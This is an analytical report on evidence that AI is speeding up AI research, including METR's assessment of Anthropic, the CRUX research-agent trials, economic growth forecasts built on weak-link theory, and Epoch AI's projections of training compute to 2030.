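By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own contribution. If Anthropic graded both months in the same way, a consistent bias in the grading would distort the 26 per cent figure more than the increase since February.

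A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is not enough by itself to explain a doubling of progress. Suppose the index measures shares of working time, and the work Claude leads now takes no time. The remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of any larger speed-up has to come from the tasks on which people and Claude work together.

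The speed-up in researchers' work would have to be large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how large in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

First, progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three from software. Software then has to improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two thirds of the progress. Because METR's result is uncertain, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

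Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing power, doubling software progress takes four times as much work from researchers, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff numbers are growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need a tenfold speed-up, as if each had ten working days for every calendar day.

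Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but such reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and wording. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the automation index. Even if the work Claude leads took no time, people would have to do everything else more than seven times as fast. That seems a large speedup for tasks in which they are still closely involved, so either the index understates Claude's help or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The figure also assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments. If it couldn't, no number of AI researchers could have doubled Anthropic's progress.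 So if METR's guess about the cause is right, it is evidence that a shortage of computing power isn't yet a hard limit.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In *Notes*, METR's collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done.

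### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks because those are the ones tests can score. Its time horizons had the same limitation, so its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to go further by adding some more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The update reported results for public models on 20 November.

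The trend has held on work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's earlier chart and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year.

The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its researchers' work, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at tasks like these too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

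Other evaluators have found the same difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified.

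Mathematics shows how far AI can get when checking is easy. Patel describes models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. The Olympiad gold medal followed in 2025, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Patel infers that AI research will go the same way, because much of it is combining known ideas and testing them, which AI already does well in mathematics. The transformer dates from 2017, but many researchers had already found its central mechanism useful. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

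The philosopher Toby Ord objected to reading too much into the mathematical results, because he sees very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. The limitation should also matter less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand their subject and so value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures.

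That is a good answer about what companies want, but the inference also depends on how easily they can tell whether a method works. A computer can check every step of a proof and reject any that is invalid, whereas an AI experiment uses scarce chips and gives a noisy result. If an AI proposes 1,000 useless changes to a training method and one in twenty passes the test by chance, the laboratory has 50 false improvements to rule out, probably with larger and more expensive experiments.

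Patel's argument is therefore strongest for the initial training of models, where good measurements already exist, and weakest for deciding which abilities to aim for and how to test them. The models failed a small trial of that kind of work, METR's request for new tests.

### Two papers that experts rejected

The CRUX project's *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough trial of AI on open-ended research, and it deliberately avoided ordinary peer review. AI-written papers had already passed peer review, including one accepted at a workshop in 2025, but reviewers' decisions are erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI can also produce papers cheaply, and developers need not reveal how many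 they submitted. If each weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

Instead, Kirgis and colleagues found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each team's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data that differs from its usual input. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

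The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering unaided, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and had reviewed the literature. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' first ideas.

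The agents lacked judgement about what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ideas on small tests, abandoned them all and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

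The AI reviewers' verdicts are relevant to Patel's argument because, if AI can reliably recognise bad research, companies could use its verdicts to train models to do better research, as they use proof checkers in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Several members of the core team openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. To check whether the model or its software caused the failures, the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

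Neither model is among the strongest available in December 2026. Anthropic had limited its more capable Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so the team couldn't test what the company's own staff could use. But later systems have not obviously overcome the problem. In the October study *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents also chose what to investigate. Two AI reviewers scored the five resulting papers high on correctness but low on generality and clarity, and mostly rated them good enough for a workshop but not a main conference.

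CRUX is compatible with METR's assessment. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". METR (2026) didn't think it likely that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, could fully automate AI research. An AI that can't choose a research direction may still save researchers a great deal of time by doing the engineering.

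### From delegated tasks to faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, a member of the CRUX team who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, made a more general objection in a September note on the Substack account aisnakeoil, responding to Anthropic's automation index. He argued that people were treating six different things as if each implied the next. This table lists each one with the evidence available by late 2026.

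| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Delegating tasks to AI | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August |
| Automating tasks completely | None at Anthropic in August |
| Automating the whole research process | Experts rejected both CRUX papers |
| Faster progress | About twofold at Anthropic, on well-specified tasks |
| Recursive self-improvement | OpenAI said in September that no fully autonomous form was happening |
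| Intelligence explosion | None |

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. Narayanan expects the same when AI can do every task that people know how to specify, because people will still do the essential but hard-to-describe work in between, and their speed will limit the whole process.

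Another part of the argument would hold even if AI had no weaknesses. By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Companies may also pursue productivity instead of real progress, because productivity is easy to see and progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

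METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, partly answers this. METR compared how quickly models improved, which is a closer measure of progress than a count of delegated tasks or lines of code. Narayanan was right that delegation doesn't guarantee faster progress. If METR's estimate is right, though, full automation isn't necessary for it, because progress sped up before AI had fully automated any of the tasks that Anthropic measured.

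The software precedent is also an imperfect guide to AI research, because a better model can help build the next one, while better code doesn't write more code by itself. Even with a human bottleneck, research could speed up a lot, depending on how much of the work people have to do.

Narayanan's point about hindsight is harder to answer. Test scores could rise twice as fast while the models' usefulness grows more slowly. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, couldn't replace a video editor. But Patel expects narrow skill at AI research to produce models that are better in general, as happened between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That is plausible, but no one has yet measured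 whether research since October 2025 has had this effect.

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

METR's estimate comes from a single company, and most of the public information about other companies is about how much they use AI. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The increase shows that they find the agents worth running, but not that OpenAI's models are improving faster, and nostalgebraist saw no second acceleration in the models' scores.

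A doubling at Anthropic also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company can also move to a faster pace and stay there. Staying there would still require more help from AI every year, since ideas get harder to find, but the feedback from better AI to faster research would be too weak to increase the pace further.

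The index can't yet distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic's score rises by about 29 points a year on METR's recent trend. The table compares a constant rate with one that doubles smoothly over the next twelve months.

| Months from now | Points gained at a constant rate | Points gained if the rate doubles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 29 | 42 | 13 |

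The difference after three months is smaller than the 1.6 to 1.7 point gap between two models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same one. After a year the difference would be easy to see, if the tests can still measure it. METR warned that Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on a growing number of tests.

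## Could faster AI research leave the economy changing slowly?

Even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a hospital or bank gains nothing until someone builds a better model into a product, staff start using it and managers reorganise work around it. If those steps take as long as they did with earlier technologies, AI research could become ten times faster while most people's work changed at the usual pace.

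### From a better model to a changed economy

In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument that AI is a normal technology on this gap. They separate three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, making products with them, and people and organisations deciding to use those products. Early adopters can take up a tool within weeks, but changing jobs, firms and laws to suit it can take decades.

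| Stage | Example in medicine | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model that predicts how molecules behave | Ideas, researchers, chips |
| Application | Software that proposes new drugs | Access to data, testing on real problems |
| Early adoption | A few drug companies use the software | Cost, trust, safety rules |
| Adaptation | Companies, regulators and hospitals change how they work | Laws, contracts, training, professional habits |

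Recursive self-improvement would directly speed up only invention. AI that writes software also shortens the second stage, but it can't make a hospital board, a union and an insurer agree on new working practices any sooner.

The limits on how quickly organizations can adopt AI are tightest where mistakes do serious harm. A company can use a chatbot to draft adverts on the day it is released, because a bad advert does little harm. A careful hospital would spend months testing a system that sets insulin doses, even if no regulator required it to.

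Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI cut discovery to a single day, the drug would reach patients after eight years instead of thirteen, only 1.6 times as fast. Clinical trials would still be slow because people have to take the drug and researchers have to wait to see whether it helps or harms them.

AI could still increase the number of new drugs. If one in ten candidates now passes its trials, and better predictions raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. The eight-year wait would delay this gain without reducing it.

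Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that the discussion usually ends too early. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for example by accepting more computer simulation.

In their November 2026 essay, they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to study recursive self-improvement. But they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects appear.

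The 2025 essay simply rejected scenarios of very fast takeoff. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was more guarded and said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The second claim matters more here because it implies that the later stages would stay slow even if research sped up.

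### How much would unlimited software be worth?

Economists can estimate how far the slow parts of an economy hold back the rest. They use the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that determines whether extra thinking can replace experiments in AI research, but apply it to all the tasks in the economy. Let *s* be the share of output that comes from some group of tasks, and σ the elasticity. If AI could do unlimited amounts of those tasks and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

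(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US output. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited software would raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 per cent. The gain is small because other inputs still limit output. A restaurant with perfect, free booking software, for example, still needs a cook, a kitchen and food. By the same formula, unlimited productivity in tasks worth half of output would double output.

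| Share of output that AI can do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| One third (mental work) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| Half | 35% more | twice as much | 8 times as much |
| 90% | 2.7 times as much | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

The one-third figure comes from Jones and Tonetti's assumption that half of all pay goes to work that people could do remotely on a computer.

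These gains are probably too small, because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, which leaves the people who used to do the automated work idle. Suppose AI takes over half of the economy's work when σ is 0.5, and everyone who did that work moves to the other half, bringing their equipment. If they are as good at the new jobs as the people already there, the other half produces twice as much, and total output quadruples instead of doubling. Not every accountant will make a good electrician, so the true gain should lie somewhere between doubling and quadrupling.

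The results in the table also depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily machines and workers replace each other. Both figures are for economies where machines could do only some kinds of work, and nobody has measured σ in an economy with AI that can do most mental work.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They think weak links explain a lot of past growth. If Americans had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, the United States would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Growth came mostly from automating more tasks, because improving the machine for any one task soon stops helping much.

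The evidence for this history is weaker than the theory. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. When they halved the rate of automation, the estimated gap between the rates at which machines and workers improved in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

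Some of AI's effects could come quickly even if its economic gains are slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links can bring harm sooner, because breaking one link breaks the chain. A criminal with an AI that excels at software could attack the financial system long before the same AI made most industries more productive.

### Growth forecasts from almost nothing to 30 per cent

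Estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because forecasters disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and when.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest. He considered only tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 per cent of the total, and assumed an average cost saving of around 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his choice of data and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. Acemoglu's method is sound if AI's abilities stay fixed, but they have grown a great deal since 2024.

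In 2021 Tom Davidson made the opposite assumption, that machines can replace workers very effectively, and found that growth could exceed 30 per cent a year, enough to double the economy in less than three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against such explosive growth in 2023. The main argument for it is that a richer economy could build more AI workers, which would make it richer still. They weighed this against regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

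Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model simulates this feedback. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Explosive growth is one possible result. In the model, computing power is the main limit on automation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limit is how fast organisations change.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at their historical rate relative to people, and US growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have improved. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

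The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, but actual US growth averaged 2.4 per cent between 2021 and 2025. In both the fast and slow simulations, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI laboratories can't automate their own work first and advance faster than other sectors. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimate how fast an economy with weak links might grow, but not what would happen if an intelligence explosion came first.

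The blogger Bayesian Investor makes a similar complaint about timing in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is "willing to imagine". Coey says in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that weak links are the main reason economists and AI optimists expect such different growth.

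Economists expect modest growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about US growth. The median economist expected 2.5 per cent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. When asked to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory, economists expected 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s and AI specialists expected 5.3 per cent.

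Even economists who accepted the premise of very capable AI expected annual growth well below the 4.1 per cent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The reason they gave most often was that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was for electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were uncertain, however, and the median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

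Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. So more evidence that AI research is speeding up wouldn't bring their growth forecasts much closer together.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points added | AI takes over few tasks in ten years |
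| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 2.5% by 2075 | Machines improve at past rates |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 2.5% in the late 2040s | Adoption takes decades |
| The same economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% in the late 2040s | Even very capable AI spreads slowly |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Nearly 10% by 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Automation comes sooner |
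| Davidson | Over 30% | Machines replace workers very effectively |

The newest survey, which the Financial Times published in October 2026, is less precise. It covered 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of them expected many or nearly all G20 economies to get significant growth and productivity gains from AI within ten years. That suggests more confidence than Acemoglu's estimate would justify, but economists who expect an extra half a point of growth a year and those who expect ten could both agree with the statement.

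### Could AI workers bypass slow firms?

Electricity spread slowly because existing factories took a long time to change. AI that could do any remote worker's job might avoid this problem, because it could staff a new company with no existing practices to change. If that company's costs were half those of established firms, it could take their customers without waiting for them to reorganise. The same AI might also control robots, which would extend the argument to physical work.

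This argument is convincing for businesses that sell only information, such as software or market research, where a new firm needs little besides computing power and customers. But prices would also fall fastest for what they sell. If σ is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever becomes cheaper, so these businesses would soon make up a smaller part of the economy.

In other industries, new firms face many of the same limits as old ones. An AI-run drug company would need the same clinical trials as its competitors. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice and public resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A ban would apply to a start-up however efficient it was. Governments can relax such rules, though, and a country that did so first might put pressure on others to do the same.

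Physical production also takes time. Suppose the world had 100,000 robots able to do most manual jobs, and the number doubled every year. After ten years there would be about 100 million, fewer than the number of workers in the United States. Robot makers would need more motors, metal, factories and electricity for each doubling.

A change that takes ten years is slow compared with an intelligence explosion that might take months, but much faster than the spread of electricity. Physical limits are therefore a good reason to doubt that the economy would double within weeks of superintelligence, but they give little reason to expect change to take fifty years. The case for such a long delay depends more on institutions and on whether some essential tasks will always need people.

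### What the US economy shows so far

AI's clearest effect on the US economy has come from building data centres. Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* to estimate that the construction boom had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment then exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count as US output.

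Share prices rose with the boom, making people richer, and they spent more. Adding this effect brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, warned that much of the gain could vanish if AI shares fell. Business economists surveyed for NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) were optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly concerned about how companies were financing the data centres.

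Furman's estimates measure demand, so they would be the same even if the data centres stood unused. AI's effect on productivity depends on how people use it, and so far most use it lightly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

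The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate, though executives may be too hopeful about their own plans.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms were using it lightly or not at all. Its effects on productivity and the labour market looked small.

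US productivity growth has nevertheless picked up, and economists disagree about why. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* describes a rise from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year, which would make GDP per person about 7 per cent higher after a decade if it lasted. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks firms are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI.

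Others doubt that AI caused the productivity pickup. Carollo and colleagues found that most of it began before today's AI tools. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for working hours or for how intensively firms used their capacity. The economist Ilian Mihov calculated in 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) that productivity fell in 2026 when equipment is counted as well as labour.

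Furman takes a middle position. In the same article, he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. He predicted that US productivity growth would rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley imagine. In November he still called the signs of an effect "debatable and not large".

### Delay or absence?

In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth then sped up in the mid-1990s. Bove (2026) compares AI to this earlier case in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*.

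One explanation for this delay is the "J-curve", in which productivity falls before it rises. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to work out how to use AI. For a year, the firm produces 5 per cent less while working the same number of hours, so its measured productivity falls. It has gained useful knowledge, but statisticians don't count that as output. If the knowledge later makes everyone 10 per cent more productive, the firm will more than make up for the lost output.

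National figures combine firms at different points on the curve. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have found large gains, while most have barely started and some are still losing time. If a tenth gained 10 per cent and another tenth lost 5 per cent, national productivity would rise by 0.5 per cent, the amount Furman thinks AI has added since 2019. That could be the start of a large delayed effect, but the national figure would be the same if every firm had gained 0.5 per cent and would never gain more.

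Productivity growth also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from its long-run trend by 1 percentage point, and each year's difference is independent of the others. To be fairly confident that the trend has risen by *x* points, an economist needs about 4 ÷ *x*² years of data.

| Rise in yearly productivity growth | Whose figure | Years of data needed |
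|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu's estimate | About 800 |
| 0.47 points | Executives in Yotzov and colleagues | 18 |
| 0.7 points | The recent US pickup | 8 |
| 1 point | Furman's prediction in 冯 | 4 |
| 10 points | An explosive start | Less than 1 |

Detecting an acceleration in real data would take longer, because recessions affect several years in a row and the old trend is uncertain. That time is also counted only from when the effect begins. Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that AI caused it, though EIG argues that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

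Some benefits may never appear in these figures. Many chatbots are free, and RAND notes that GDP largely leaves out what free services are worth to their users. Statisticians also struggle to measure improvements in quality. These gaps could hide a moderate benefit to users, but not an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, because that forecast is about measured output.

Weak productivity data in 2026 therefore rule out very little. They show that explosive growth hasn't begun, but few forecasters expected it to by now. They are consistent with Acemoglu's small permanent effect, the slow transformation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or a sudden change in the 2030s. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, for the next 75 years an economy that will eventually automate everything grows almost exactly like one that never will.

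Comparing firms could give an answer sooner. If companies that reorganised around AI steadily outperformed similar companies that didn't, that would be good evidence that the national gains were delayed, not absent. The J-curve can explain a few bad years at a firm that is still learning, but if heavy users of AI had still not benefited by the early 2030s, delay would no longer be a good explanation.

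## Will growth in AI training inputs slow around 2030?

AI's effect on the economy may stay unclear until the early 2030s, but the supply of chips, electricity and money could test the forecasts sooner. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2024 Epoch AI compared this with peak growth rates of twofold a year for mobile phone adoption and 3.3-fold a year for genome sequencing.

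AI training inputs can't keep growing at their recent rate for long, because nothing physical can. Airliners stopped getting faster when the fuel and materials needed for more speed became too expensive. If AI has improved mainly because companies kept multiplying training inputs, progress should level off in the same way once they can't. If progress continues at the same pace after that, better methods or AI's own research must have replaced input growth as the main cause.

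People have announced a slowdown too early before. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the slowdown might already have begun. Training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models created bottlenecks in moving data between processors. CSET thought it "almost certain" that developers couldn't manage all three problems well enough to keep up the past decade's growth. Epoch AI has since estimated that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Leading companies now publish little about their training runs, so the most recent growth is less certain than the older trend.

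### What made training runs grow

A company can use more compute by spending more on chips, buying chips that do more per dollar, or training for longer. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while training time had grown 1.53-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar also grows about 1.35-fold a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.53 and by 1.35 leaves about 2, so spending on the chips for a leading run has roughly doubled every year.

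On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about half of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 30 per cent and better chips for only 20 per cent. Chip improvement is the most likely of the three to continue. The table shows what would happen if the other two faltered.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in training compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chip performance and run length | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years |
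| Spending and chip performance | 2.7-fold | 6.9 years |
| Chip performance, with spending doubling every two years | 1.9-fold | 11 years |
| Chip performance alone | 1.35-fold | 23 years |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. Only the first row of the table reaches that multiple by 2030.

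### What looked feasible in 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, asked how large a training run could be by the end of the decade if a company was willing to pay for it. The answer was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. The study examined four limits separately:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
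|---|---|---|
| Electricity, using several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips. A model learns through a long series of updates, and each must finish before the next can start, so adding chips eventually stops making training faster. This limit is too far away to matter before 2030.

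Epoch expected electricity to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts with the same equipment and training time. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a less precise number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, which is far more than any industrial site used in 2024 but a small part of US generating capacity.

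The study mostly left aside whether anyone would want to pay for this growth, and the supersonic airliner ended because too few people would pay for it. *AI in 2030* examined the economics in more depth and again found that every major input could keep growing on trend until 2030. It gave three credible reasons why the trend might break: a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or AI taking over much of the research.

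### Longer runs and longer waits

Training time will probably stop growing first. A company that starts a run today is stuck with today's methods and chips, while a competitor that waits can use better ones. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which together make a day of training about 4.05 times as productive for each year a company waits. If a run has to end by a fixed date and lasts *L* years, what it achieves is proportional to

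*L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (between eight and nine months). A twelve-month run would achieve no more than a six-month one.

Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster research would lower the limit. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the best length would be just under five months, so a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic could shorten training runs. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, expected run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20 per cent a year until 2030.

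A company can make up for this by training on more chips at once, but then it has to build data centres to hold them. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer. A developer could rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. Building a data centre took one to two years, or two to three years for a very large one. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

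Each tenfold increase in scale therefore added about a year to the wait. Epoch assumed that investors would want to see what one stage earned before paying for the next, so longer waits would delay the later stages. On the existing trend, a company would have had a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment around 2030, but allowing for the waits moved that date to about 2035.

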